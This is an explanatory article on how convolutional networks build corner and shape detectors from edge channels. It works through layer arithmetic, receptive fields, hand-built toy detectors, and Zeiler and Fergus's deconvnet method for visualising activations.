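# How convolutional networks combine edge channels into corner and shape detectors, layer by layer

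## What a convolutional layer computes and what is claimed about a stack of them

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, most common in image recognition, that passes its input through a series of similar layers. Each layer takes weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of the previous layer's output. Training on a large set of labelled examples sets the weights, adjusting them in many small steps that bring the network's answers closer to the labels.

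In trained convolutional networks, the first layer responds to edges and patches of colour, later layers respond to corners, curves and textures, and the last ones respond to things such as dog faces or keyboards. The usual explanation is that each layer combines the features detected by the layer below. A corner is two edges in a certain arrangement, so a layer that takes weighted sums of edge detectors' responses can detect corners, and the next layer can combine corners in the same way. The best-known evidence is the pictures in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Their network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and has five convolutional layers of known dimensions, so it is a convenient example for working through the arithmetic.

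### One layer

A colour photograph reaches the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, call the dimension that holds these three values the channel axis, and each channel is a different view of the same data. Zeiler and Fergus's network takes crops of 224 by 224 pixels, so its input is three channels of that size, or 150,528 numbers in all.

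A filter, or kernel, is a small block of weights. The layer places it over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum. The results from all positions form a new grid, and that grid is again a channel (many papers say "feature map"). Each filter produces one, so a layer with 96 filters turns three input channels into 96 output channels. For output channel j, the value at row r and column c is

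yⱼ(r, c) = bⱼ + Σₖ Σᵤ Σᵥ wⱼₖ(u, v) · xₖ(r + u, c + v)

Here xₖ is input channel k, u and v run over the rows and columns of the filter, wⱼₖ holds the weights that filter j applies to channel k, and bⱼ is the bias. Each filter has a separate sheet of weights for every input channel, and the sum over k adds the results from all the sheets into a single number. This sum is easy to overlook because most diagrams show a flat filter sliding over a flat image.

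The documentation for *Conv2d*, the corresponding function in the widely used PyTorch library, gives the same formula and calls the operation a cross-correlation. That is strictly the correct term, because a convolution in signal processing flips the filter vertically and horizontally before sliding it, and deep-learning software omits the flip. Dumoulin and Visin point out that the two operations are interchangeable when the weights are learned, since training can produce the mirrored filter just as well. The operation is still commonly called a convolution.

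Kira, in lecture slides for a machine-learning course at Georgia Tech, computes this sum for a 3×3 patch of brightness values with the rows 200, 150, 150; 100, 50, 100; and 25, 25, 10, using a filter with the rows 1, 0, −1; 2, 0, −2; and 1, 0, −1. The filter adds the left-hand column and subtracts the right-hand one, with double weight on the middle row, which gives (200 − 150) + 2(100 − 100) + (25 − 10) = 65. A patch that is brighter on the left than on the right gives a positive number, its mirror image gives the same number with a minus sign, and a patch of uniform brightness gives zero because the weights add up to zero. Sliding this filter over a whole photograph produces a channel that is large in absolute value along vertical edges and near zero elsewhere.

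Because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, an edge detector that works in one part of the image works in every other part. The layer also needs few weights. Each filter in the first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network is 7×7 across three colours, which makes 147 weights, or 14,112 for all 96 filters. A single unit with a separate weight for every number in the input would need 150,528. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, gives a toy demonstration of the benefit of sharing weights. A small convolutional network and a network without shared weights both learned to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of an image. When tested on shapes near the corners, where neither had seen any, the convolutional network classified every image correctly and the other got 73.3% right.

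### Thresholds, strides and pooling

After the convolution, the network applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative responses with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For Kira's filter, it keeps the 65 and turns the −65 from the mirror-image patch into 0, so the channel now marks only edges that go from light to dark, left to right. Edges that go from dark to light need a separate filter. The bias sets how strong a response must be to stay above zero. With a bias of −50, Kira's patch would still give 15, while edges with responses of 50 or less would become 0.

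Without a nonlinear function such as the ReLU between layers, depth would achieve very little. Dumoulin and Visin write a convolution as a matrix multiplication. For a 3×3 filter on a 4×4 input, the matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns, and each row contains the same nine weights in different positions, with zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by two such matrices in a row is the same as multiplying once by their product, so one layer with larger filters could compute anything that a stack of convolutions alone can. The ReLU breaks this equivalence because a sum of thresholded responses is in general not a weighted sum of the pixels.

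Stride and max pooling shrink the grids further. The stride is the distance between consecutive positions of the filter. At stride 1 the filter visits every position, and at stride 2 it visits every second one in each direction, which leaves about a quarter as many responses. Max pooling then moves a small window over each channel separately and keeps only the largest value inside it. This discards some information about position, so the pooled value often stays the same when a strong response moves by one cell. Dumoulin and Visin describe this effect as invariance to small translations. A detector for an arrangement of parts can therefore respond even when the parts are only roughly in place.

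The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network applies its filters at stride 2, applies a ReLU, and then pools over 3×3 windows, also at stride 2. It outputs 96 channels of 55×55. The layer also normalises contrast by rescaling responses across the channels, which does not widen the input area that each response depends on.

### What a second-layer filter reads

The second layer performs the same operation on the 96 channels that the first layer produced, so k in the formula runs from 1 to 96 instead of 1 to 3. Each filter has 5 × 5 × 96 = 2,400 weights, arranged in a block with one 5 × 5 sheet for each first-layer channel. Suppose that channel 12 marks vertical edges. If the filter has a large positive weight near the top of sheet 12, a vertical edge slightly above the current position raises the unit's response ("unit" is the usual word for a channel considered as a detector). If the weight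 there is negative, the edge lowers the response. A filter with the right weights on two edge channels detects corners.

The designer chooses whether every filter receives every channel. PyTorch's "groups" setting divides the channels into blocks; with two groups, each half of the filters receives only half of the input. Zeiler and Fergus started from a network by Krizhevsky and colleagues, which ran on two graphics processors and so left out some of the connections between them. Zeiler and Fergus added those connections, so filters in their version can combine any of the channels.

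The filters contain many weights. *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) builds on the smaller, "fast" version of this network and lists 256 filters in the second layer, 384 in each of the third and fourth, and 256 in the fifth. From the third layer on, each filter covers 3×3 positions, so a filter in the third layer has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights, and one in the fourth or fifth has 3,456. The five layers together have about 3.7 million weights.

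Zeiler and Fergus remark that visualisation had mostly stopped at the first layer, where a projection to pixels is possible. The weights in that layer apply to red, green and blue, so anyone can display a filter as a small colour image and see a stripe or a blob. The 2,400 weights of a second-layer filter apply to edge responses, so they can't be displayed as a colour image in the same way.

### How much of the image one response can depend on

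The receptive field of a response is the region of the input image that can affect it. In the first layer it is simply the filter, 7 pixels across. Higher up it grows, because each number that a filter reads already summarises a patch. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula for any network with a single path from input to output. If the successive windows have widths k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, and the strides are s₁, s₂, s₃, then the receptive field is

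r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

Pooling counts as a step, with its own window and stride. Each step widens the receptive field by one less than its window width, multiplied by the spacing in pixels between neighbouring numbers in its input. That spacing is the product of all earlier strides. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the second convolution also has stride 2. He and colleagues list this stride, and *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), a review of such architectures, confirms it. The last three convolutions have stride 1.

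| Step | Window | Stride | Spacing of its inputs (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 27 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 43 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 75 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 107 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 139 |

At the second convolution, for instance, the inputs are 4 pixels apart and cover 11 pixels each, so five in a row span 4 × 4 + 11 = 27 pixels. The last figure in the table, 139 pixels, agrees with *Faster R-CNN* (2015), an object detection paper. *Faster R-CNN* slides one more 3×3 window over the final convolutional layer of this network and gives the resulting receptive field as 171 pixels, which is 139 + 2 × 16.

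A first-layer unit has a window about 3% as wide as the image, which can hold an edge or a dot but usually not a wheel. By the fifth convolution the window is 139 pixels wide, or 62% of the image's width. These widths are upper limits, and most units probably draw on a good deal less. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the pixels with a real influence on a response occupy only a fraction of the theoretical field. The influence follows a Gaussian distribution, strongest in the middle and fading outwards.

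### Where the idea came from

The idea that vision builds complicated detectors out of simple ones comes from physiology. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and the cells did not respond to the usual stimulus, round spots of light and dark. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts how one cell in 1958, after hours of recording, suddenly "went off like a machine gun" as they slid a new stimulus into the apparatus. Such cells responded to edges of a particular orientation. Hubel and Wiesel called a cell simple if, among other things, it had separate excitatory and inhibitory regions that balanced each other under diffuse light. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor models for visual receptive fields* sets out this criterion, which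 Kira's filter also meets. Complex cells were also selective for orientation, but their response depended much less on where the edge lay. According to *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model*, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell is selective for orientation because it receives input from several cells at an earlier stage whose receptive fields lie along a line.

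Convolution and pooling closely resemble simple and complex cells because they descend from models of the visual system, as Yuille and Kersten (2026) describe in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*. Early filters in the mammalian visual system resemble Gabor filters (localised stripes that respond to an edge or grating of one orientation), while neurons higher up are more specific to particular patterns and less sensitive to position. The first notable computational model to try to reproduce this was the "neocognitron", a layered network that Fukushima (1980) simulated on a digital computer in *Neocognitron*. It organised itself through "learning without a teacher", that is, without labels. After it had seen a set of patterns repeatedly, each cell in the last layer responded to only one pattern. Fukushima reported that shifting the pattern's position or slightly changing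 its shape or size did not affect the response.

In 1989, LeCun and colleagues kept the layered arrangement and trained the weights on labelled examples, which gave the convolutional network its modern form. For two decades these networks did well at tasks such as reading handwritten digits and finding faces. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a much larger one in the annual contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Zeiler and Fergus give its error rate as 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, and add that nobody had a clear idea why it worked so well. There was already an explanation, about half a century old and borrowed from research on cat vision, but nobody had looked inside a large trained network to see whether it was true there.

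### The claim in three parts

The explanation runs together three statements, and they need different kinds of evidence:

1. No layer contains special machinery for corners, curves or objects.
2. Units in later layers detect arrangements of what units in earlier layers have detected.
3. The patterns that units detect grow more complex with depth.

The architecture has no special machinery for building corner or shape detectors. All five convolutional layers in Zeiler and Fergus's network apply the formula above, differing only in the number and size of their filters, in stride, and in whether pooling follows. The training labels name the 1,000 categories, and none marks an edge or a corner. If a channel becomes a corner detector, it does so because detecting corners helped the network tell the categories apart. The design is still far from neutral, because it forces every unit to start from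 a small neighbourhood, treat all positions alike, and tolerate small shifts. These constraints, which its designers took from the physiology, can be expected to favour a hierarchy of local patterns.

Later layers of any such network detect arrangements in a weak sense, since a second-layer unit's only input is first-layer responses at various positions. The more interesting claim is that someone who knows what the 96 channels respond to can look at the 2,400 weights of a filter and see why it responds to a corner. This claim could fail if the weights were spread over all the channels in no discernible order. It could also fail if each channel responded to several unrelated things, because a sum over the channels would then be hard to describe as an arrangement of anything. Testing the claim requires both examining the weights and knowing independently what the lower channels do.

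Showing that units respond to more complex patterns in later layers requires looking at which images, or which parts of images, excite the units of each layer. Zeiler and Fergus did this and reported corners in the second layer and entire objects in the fifth. The growth of the receptive field is not enough to show it, because a network with random weights has the same receptive fields of 7, 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels. Stacking layers does not guarantee it either. A filter with a weight of 1 at the centre of one sheet and zeros everywhere else just copies a channel to the next layer, at lower resolution if the stride is 2, and nothing in the formula prevents training from finding such filters.

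Kaiming He and colleagues studied the fifth layer of a network of the same general type by searching ImageNet for the images that most strongly activated its filters. One filter responded most to a circular shape, another to a ∧ shape, and a third to a ∨ shape. Two straight strokes that meet at a point are not obviously more complex than a second-layer corner, although they are much larger and may come in more varieties. "Complex" has no agreed measure here, and people mostly judge it by eye from pictures. The pictures also don't show how a unit produces its response. Two networks could show the same progression from edges to dog faces even if only one of them had weights arranged in a way people could interpret.

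## How two edge channels make a corner detector

Three filters in two layers are enough to build a corner detector by hand. We know exactly what each channel responds to because we choose the weights instead of training them, and the numbers are small enough to check.

The image I has brightness 1 wherever the row and the column are both at least 3, and brightness 0 elsewhere. It is a bright region with its top-left corner at row 3, column 3, and it continues to the right and downwards beyond the part printed below. The first layer subtracts neighbouring pixels to produce two channels:

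V(r, c) = ReLU(I(r, c) − I(r, c − 1))

H(r, c) = ReLU(I(r, c) − I(r − 1, c))

V marks vertical edges where the image gets brighter from left to right, and H marks horizontal edges where it gets brighter from top to bottom. The second layer has one filter, which adds two values from each channel and a bias of −3:

C(r, c) = ReLU(V(r, c) + V(r + 1, c) + H(r, c) + H(r, c + 1) − 3)

These are the image, the two channels, the second layer's sum before the bias, and its output:

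```
image I      channel V    channel H    sum          output C
0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0    0 0 1 0 0    0 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 1    0 0 1 0 0    0 0 1 1 1    0 1 4 2 2    0 0 1 0 0
0 0 1 1 1    0 0 1 0 0    0 0 0 0 0    0 0 2 0 0    0 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 1    0 0 1 0 0    0 0 0 0 0    0 0 2 0 0    0 0 0 0 0
```

At the corner, both channels contribute 2, so the sum is 4. Further down the vertical edge, V still contributes 2 but H contributes nothing, while along the horizontal edge H contributes 2 and V nothing. The sum is 1 at the two positions where the filter covers only the end of an edge. After the bias is added, only the corner is above zero.

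The second-layer filter has one 2×2 sheet of weights per channel. The sheet for V has ones in its left column, and the sheet for H has ones in its top row. Together, they detect a vertical edge that runs down from the current position and a horizontal edge that runs right from it. Placing the ones differently lets a filter detect other arrangements of edges from the same two channels. For example, a filter with ones for V at the two positions above and for H at the two positions to the left detects the inside corner of a bright field with a dark top-left quadrant.

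### AND, OR and NOT

If the channels contain only zeros and ones, the sum is the number of edge pieces present, out of four, and the bias sets how many are needed for the unit to respond. A bias of −3 requires all four, which makes the unit an AND. A bias of −2 requires any three, and a bias of 0 requires only one, which makes the unit an OR. For example, suppose a bright line one pixel thick starts at row 3, column 3 and runs to the right. The row below it is dark, so V(4, 3) is 0 and the sum at the line's end is 3. The unit's output there is 0 at a bias of −3 but positive at −2. Unlike a logic gate, the unit outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds the threshold. At a bias of −1, straight edges give 1 and the corner gives 3.

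Negative weights act as a logical NOT, which lets the unit distinguish a corner from a crossing. Suppose that two long edges cross, so that the four quadrants around the crossing have brightness 0 at top left, 1 at top right, 1 at bottom left and 2 at bottom right. V is 1 all the way up and down column 3, and H is 1 all the way along row 3, so the sum at the crossing is 4, the same as at a corner. To separate the two cases, the unit also takes V from one row higher and H from one column further left, each with a weight of −2. Both values are 0 at a true corner, so the sum remains 4, but both are 1 at the crossing, so the sum falls to 0. The unit now responds only when two edges meet at this position and do not continue beyond it.

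### Tolerance to position

In a review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) say that the second layer of a typical network detects particular arrangements of edges "regardless of small variations in the edge positions". The toy detector does not tolerate such variations. If the pixel at the tip of the corner is dark, which rounds the corner off slightly, the highest sum anywhere is 3 and the unit stays at zero.

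Max pooling fixes this by replacing each value of V and H with the largest value in a 2×2 window that extends one step down and one step right. In the rounded corner, the edge pieces have moved by one cell, but each window still contains one, so the sum at row 3, column 3 rises from 2 to 4 and the unit responds. Straight edges still give no more than 2. Pooling makes the detector less precise, because the original sharp corner now produces a sum of 4 at four neighbouring positions instead of one. The pooled unit also responds to edges that come close to each other without meeting.

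### Without the first ReLU

If the first layer applies no ReLU, V and H are plain differences of pixels, and the second layer's sum is a weighted sum of pixels too. Writing out all the terms and collecting them gives a single 3×3 filter:

```
 0 -1 -1
-1  2  1
-1  1  0
```

The central 2, for instance, appears because both V(r, c) and H(r, c) contain the pixel I(r, c). The same thing happens with any two convolutions in a row. In one dimension, let the first layer's filter for channel m have weights pₘ(v), and let the second layer apply weights qₘ(u) to that channel. The output at position r is then the sum of qₘ(u) · pₘ(v) · x(r + u + v) over all m, u and v. Collecting the terms that share the same t = u + v gives one filter with the weights

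W(t) = Σₘ Σᵤ qₘ(u) · pₘ(t − u)

If the two filters have widths k₁ and k₂, then t takes k₁ + k₂ − 1 different values, which is the width of the merged filter. In the toy network, this width is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The number of channels in between doesn't affect the width, because the sum over m combines them all.

A PyTorch forum user tried this merger on a larger scale in the thread *How to collapse a serie of 2d convolutions*. One layer turned 100 channels into 25, and the next turned those 25 into one, both with 5×5 filters. The two layers have 63,125 weights, but a single 9×9 filter over the 100 channels gives the same output with 8,100. The user's first attempt failed because PyTorch slides its filters without flipping them. The minus sign in pₘ(t − u) means that one of the two filters has to be flipped before merging.

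*ExpandNets* (Guo, Alvarez and Salzmann, 2018) uses the equivalence deliberately. It expands each layer of a small network into several linear layers, trains the longer network, and then compresses it algebraically to its original size. The extra layers are meant to improve training and add nothing to what the finished network can compute.

The merged 3×3 filter also detects the corner. It gives 4 there and 2 on the straight edges, and with a bias of −3 and a ReLU it produces the output grid above. The first ReLU has no effect on this image because the image never gets darker from left to right or from top to bottom, so no difference is negative. Because one large filter with a threshold can match a fixed corner template, this example alone doesn't justify using two layers, which would take tasks that a template cannot do.

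### A dark corner and a bright corner

One such task is to respond to a corner regardless of which side is brighter. An edge filter such as Kira's changes the sign of its response when the contrast reverses, and the ReLU then discards one of the two edges.

No choice of weights and bias lets the unit fire on both a patch and its negative without also firing on blank grey. If a patch x has brightness values between 0 and 1, its negative is 1 − x, with light and dark swapped, and the average of the two is a uniform grey patch of brightness 0.5. Because the weighted sum is linear, the unit's value for the grey patch, before the ReLU and with the bias included, is the average of its values for x and 1 − x. If the unit fires on both, those values are positive, so their average is positive and the unit also fires on grey. The same limit holds for any linear classifier. LeCun and colleagues explain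 in their review that such a classifier can only divide its input space into half-spaces, and a half-space that contains two points also contains everything on the line between them.

A second layer solves the problem by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which gives the absolute value of x. Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025), in *Easing Optimization Paths*, draw this as a small network with weights of +1 and −1 and compare it to a full-wave rectifier, a circuit that makes both halves of an alternating current flow in the same direction. For the corner detector, the first layer needs four channels instead of two, one for edges that get brighter and one for edges that get darker in each direction. If the second-layer filter gives both channels in each pair the same weights, its sum is 4 for either a bright corner on black or a black corner on white, and 0 for any blank image.

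The unit also loses the sign of each edge, so it gives the same output, 4, for a region that is brighter than the area above it but darker than the area to its left. A network that needs to exclude such cases can build separate detectors for bright and dark corners and add their outputs in a third layer, as an OR of two ANDs.

Trained networks do learn filters of opposite sign. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) examined AlexNet, the 2012 network by Krizhevsky and colleagues. They paired each filter with its nearest opposite, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. In the first layer, most filters had a partner close to their negative, much closer than random filters would have. The effect faded in deeper layers. They attribute these pairs to the ReLU, which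 erases negative responses, so the network has to learn a second filter to recover them.

They then built the pairing into the network, so that every filter passes on both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) as separate channels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, this reduced the average error from 38.5% to 36.2% with half as many weights. Passing on only the absolute value gave an error of 37.2%. Later layers can evidently use the sign of an edge, so it is better to keep both channels, which later filters can either merge or use separately. Some filters do merge them. For example, InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, contains edge units that respond to both polarities.

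### Straight edges and opposite corners

Besides polarity, straight edges are also an obstacle for a single filter. The 3×3 template gives 2 on them and depends on the bias to suppress this response. A safer filter would give exactly 0 on every straight edge, however strong, and a positive value on the corner.

The area around a point has four quadrants, and TL, TR, BL and BR are the total weights that the filter places on the top-left, top-right, bottom-left and bottom-right quadrants. The filter's response to a single quadrant of brightness 1 on black is the total weight in that quadrant. A vertical edge with its right half bright gives TR + BR, which must be 0. Likewise, a horizontal edge gives BL + BR = 0 when its lower half is bright and TL + TR = 0 when its upper half is bright. Therefore TR = −BR, and TL = −TR = BR. This means the filter responds identically to a bright top-left quadrant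 and a bright bottom-right quadrant, although these are corners that point in opposite directions.

The result extends beyond right angles if the filter gives 0 on straight edges of every orientation through the point. When such an edge rotates slightly about the point, the bright half gains a sliver on one side and loses the opposite sliver. Since the response stays at 0, the two slivers must contribute equally to it. Any wedge is made up of such slivers, so the filter responds equally to any wedge and the wedge opposite it.

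A single filter therefore has one of two faults. Either it responds to some straight edges, in which case an edge with enough contrast will exceed any threshold, or it responds to none of them and can't distinguish a corner from its opposite. The filter with rows 1, −1 and −1, 1 has the second fault. It gives 0 on vertical and horizontal edges through its centre and 1 on a bright quadrant at either the top left or the bottom right. It can also respond to some diagonal edges, because one that passes slightly off-centre can leave only one of the filter's four pixels bright.

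Zetzsche, Krieger and Mayer (2001), in *Nonlinear AND interactions between frequency components*, trace the difficulty to the nature of linear systems. Any image is a sum of gratings, patterns of parallel stripes that vary in only one direction. A linear filter's response to the image is the sum of its responses to those gratings. A linear filter that responds to no grating therefore responds to no image, so one that responds to corners must also respond to some grating, even though gratings contain no corners. In the terms of Zetzsche and colleagues, linear filters can only form OR-combinations of such one-dimensional patterns, and selectivity for corners needs something like an AND.

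### Where the toy detector breaks

The toy detector's AND is crude because it works only at the right contrast. If the bright region has brightness 0.5 instead of 1, all four edge pieces at the corner are 0.5, so they sum to 2 and the unit doesn't fire. If a straight edge goes from 0 to 2, the two edge pieces in the filter's window sum to 4, and the unit fires with the same output as for a corner of brightness 1.

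For brightness b against black, the corner gives 4b and the straight edge gives 2b. With a bias of −3, the detector finds corners only above b = 0.75 and rejects straight edges only up to b = 1.5. A different bias moves this range, but the upper limit is always twice the lower one. To separate all corners from all straight edges, the faintest corner must give more than the strongest straight edge, so contrasts must vary by less than a factor of two. In an ordinary photograph they vary by far more.

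The weights of −2 from the crossing example help by inhibiting the unit's response to straight edges. On a long vertical edge, the unit adds two pieces of V and subtracts twice the piece above them, which gives 2b − 2b = 0 at any contrast. The corner still gives 4b. Since the bias no longer has to suppress straight edges, it can be much smaller. With a bias of −1, the corner of brightness 0.5 gives an output of 1 and the straight edge of brightness 2 gives 0.

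Without the first ReLU, the unit could not tell opposite corners apart, because it would be a linear filter that does not respond to vertical or horizontal edges. For example, if V and H are plain differences, a bright region in the opposite quadrant, above row 3 and to the left of column 3, gives a sum of 4 at row 3, column 3, the same as the original corner. With the ReLU, both channels are 0 throughout that part of the image, so the sum is 0 too.

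Vision researchers call this arrangement end-stopping. Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1965 that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond much more to line ends and corners than to long lines. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations* models such a cell by subtracting the responses of two complex cells from that of a simple cell with the same preferred orientation, then setting negative results to zero. The complex cells lie half a receptive field away from the simple cell along that orientation. A long straight edge excites all three cells, so the subtraction cancels the response. When an edge ends or bends, at least one of the complex cells is less active, so part of the response remains.

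The toy version still responds to some diagonal edges. On a pixel grid, a 45-degree edge is a staircase of tiny corners, and the inhibited unit outputs 2b − 1 along such an edge when its lower-right side is brighter. To prevent this response, the network would need a channel for diagonal edges, with negative weights on that channel too.

Contrast normalisation instead rescales the edge responses before they reach the second layer. For example, the network can divide each value of V and H by the largest edge response nearby plus a small constant ε. A corner of brightness b then gives 4b / (b + ε), which exceeds 3 whenever b is greater than 3ε, while a straight edge gives 2b / (b + ε), which is always less than 2. The original bias of −3 therefore works over a very wide range of contrasts. The constant ε prevents faint noise in a blank area from being amplified into full-strength edges. The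 size of the area used for rescaling also matters. If the network divides by an average over the whole image, a dim photograph and a bright one give the same result, but a faint corner next to a strong edge can still be lost.

A network can also compute the AND directly. In *Bio-inspired Min-Nets Improve the Performance and Robustness of Deep Networks*, Grüning and Barth (2022) take the minimum of two filters' outputs, which is large only if both are large. In the toy detector, the two outputs would be V(r, c) + V(r + 1, c) and H(r, c) + H(r, c + 1). On a straight edge one output is 0, so the minimum is 0 at any contrast, and at the corner it is 2b.

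| Detector | Corner, b = 0.5 | Corner, b = 1 | Corner, b = 2 | Straight edge, b = 0.5 | Straight edge, b = 1 | Straight edge, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, bias −3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With inhibition, bias −1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With normalisation, bias −3 (ε close to 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum of the two parts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum is also stricter about the pattern itself, because a strong vertical edge cannot make up for a missing horizontal one. In a weighted sum it can, since a rise in one part can offset a fall in the other. An ordinary network can compute the minimum with an additional layer, since the minimum of two numbers x and y is x − ReLU(x − y). *FP-nets as novel deep networks inspired by vision* (Grüning, Martinetz and Barth, 2022) likewise notes that conventional filters with ReLUs can produce ANDs in general,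 but need larger networks.

Experiments have measured how much an explicit AND helps in practice. Grüning and Barth replaced a few blocks in two standard types of network with minimum units and tested them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The modified networks had a lower average error at every size tested, with fewer weights. Grüning and colleagues used multiplication instead of the minimum and also tested on ImageNet, which is much harder. There, the error of a 50-layer network fell from 23.61% to 23.24%, with slightly more weights. This gain is small, so ordinary networks probably either build most of the ANDs they need from weighted sums and ReLUs or work without many of them.

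Grüning and colleagues also checked what their trained units had learned by presenting a bright square and a dark square and comparing each unit's responses in the uniform interior, along the straight sides and at the corners. Many units preferred corners, to widely varying degrees, even though the network was trained only to classify correctly. But more than 15% had learned two nearly identical filters, so multiplying them did not produce an AND of different features. Such units were more common in deeper layers. Units that looked like the textbook model, with two clearly oriented filters whose product picks out a corner, were "rather rare". Most of the others were hard to describe by simple properties such as orientation.

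## How Zeiler and Fergus traced an activation back to pixels

A first-layer filter, displayed as a small image, is the pattern that excites its unit most for a given overall contrast. A second-layer filter can't be displayed this way, because its weights apply to edge responses rather than pixels. Without ReLUs and pooling, one could merge the two layers into a single larger filter, like the 3×3 corner template above, and display that. But ReLUs and pooling make the merged filter depend on the image. A ReLU that outputs zero removes its channel from the sum at that position, and max pooling keeps only the largest response in each region, so the connections in use vary from one photograph to another. Because a second-layer unit therefore has no single template, Zeiler and Fergus started from a particular photograph and traced one activation back towards its pixels.

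### The backward pass

Their tool is a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which performs the operations of a convolutional network in reverse. Zeiler and colleagues had introduced deconvnets in 2010 as a way to learn features without labels. In the 2013 work the deconvnet learns nothing and takes all its filters from the trained network under study. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run a photograph forward through the network. For every pooling window, record which position held the largest value. These records are the "switches".
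2. Pick one activation, meaning one channel at one position, and set all other activations in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position that its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify: apply a ReLU to the unpooled values.
5. Filter: apply the layer's own filters in transposed form. The result is an approximate reconstruction of the output of the layer below.
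6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the reconstruction consists of pixels.

In the notation used earlier, with stride 1, the transposed filtering is

x̂ₖ(r, c) = Σⱼ Σᵤ Σᵥ wⱼₖ(u, v) · ŷⱼ(r − u, c − v)

Each value ŷⱼ adds a copy of filter j, multiplied by that value, to the channels below, and the copies sum where they overlap. Zeiler and Fergus describe this step as flipping each filter vertically and horizontally because of the minus signs. They rectify the reconstructions to keep them non-negative, like the values after each ReLU in the forward pass.

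Unpooling can't restore the original channel, since pooling has discarded most of it. Suppose that the network pools a 4×4 channel over separate 2×2 windows, and that the backward pass later delivers four values for those windows:

```
channel     pooled    from above    unpooled      rectified
1 0 0 2     3 2       6 -1          0 0 0 -1      0 0 0 0
3 0 1 0     5 4       0  2          6 0 0  0      6 0 0 0
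0 5 0 4                             0 0 0  2      0 0 0 2
2 0 1 0                             0 0 0  0      0 0 0 0
```

The maximum of the top-left window, 3, was in the window's lower-left cell, so the 6 goes there. The switches record only the positions of the maxima, so none of the original values return. If the photograph shifted slightly and the 3 appeared one cell higher, the 6 would also go one cell higher. This is how the reconstruction follows an edge's exact position, which pooling had blurred.

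For the hand-built corner detector, the remaining steps start from an output of 1 at row 3, column 3. Transposing the second-layer filter puts a 1 at each of the four edge pieces, two in V and two in H. All four are positive, so rectifying changes nothing. Each V piece then adds 1 to its own pixel and subtracts 1 from the pixel to its left, and each H piece adds 1 to its own pixel and subtracts 1 from the pixel above. The sum is the merged 3×3 filter from the previous section, so the picture matches the detector's weights. It is bright at the corner and below and to the right of it, and dark above and to the left.

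For the version with inhibition, the picture is incomplete. That detector also has weights of −2 on the continuations of the two edges, so it rejects crossings and long straight lines. The transposed filter gives −2 at those places and the rectification sets them to zero, so the picture differs from the earlier one only in overall strength. A viewer could not tell a unit that fires on any two edges from one that fires only when the edges end. In a larger network, negative weights can still cancel positive contributions where the two overlap, but the deconvnet never displays a unit's inhibition directly.

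The toy detector has no pooling, so the calculation depended on the image only through the strength of the activation. In a network with pooling, it also depends on the switches recorded for that image.

### Nine activations beside nine patches

One projection shows the pattern that excited a unit in one patch of one photograph. To see the range of patterns that excite a unit, Zeiler and Fergus searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for the nine strongest activations of each channel they displayed. They projected each of the nine separately and printed the projections beside the image patches they came from. Nine examples give at least some information about a unit's invariances, the changes in its input that leave its response high. Erhan and colleagues had proposed in 2009 searching for the one image that excites a unit most, but Zeiler and Fergus objected that a single optimum gives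 no information about these invariances.

The patches show everything inside the unit's receptive field, while the projections are meant to keep only the structure that contributed to the activation. For one fifth-layer channel, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed the grass behind the objects. The patches also help the viewer avoid reading too much into a projection, which is faint, partly grey, and easier to misinterpret than a photograph.

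Zeiler and Fergus also warn that the projections are not samples from the model. A deconvnet only reweights structure from an existing photograph. Unlike a generative model, it has no learned distribution from which to produce new images. A projection showing a dog's eyes and nose therefore doesn't mean that the network has stored a picture of a dog's face that it could reproduce without the photograph.

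### Three ways back through a ReLU

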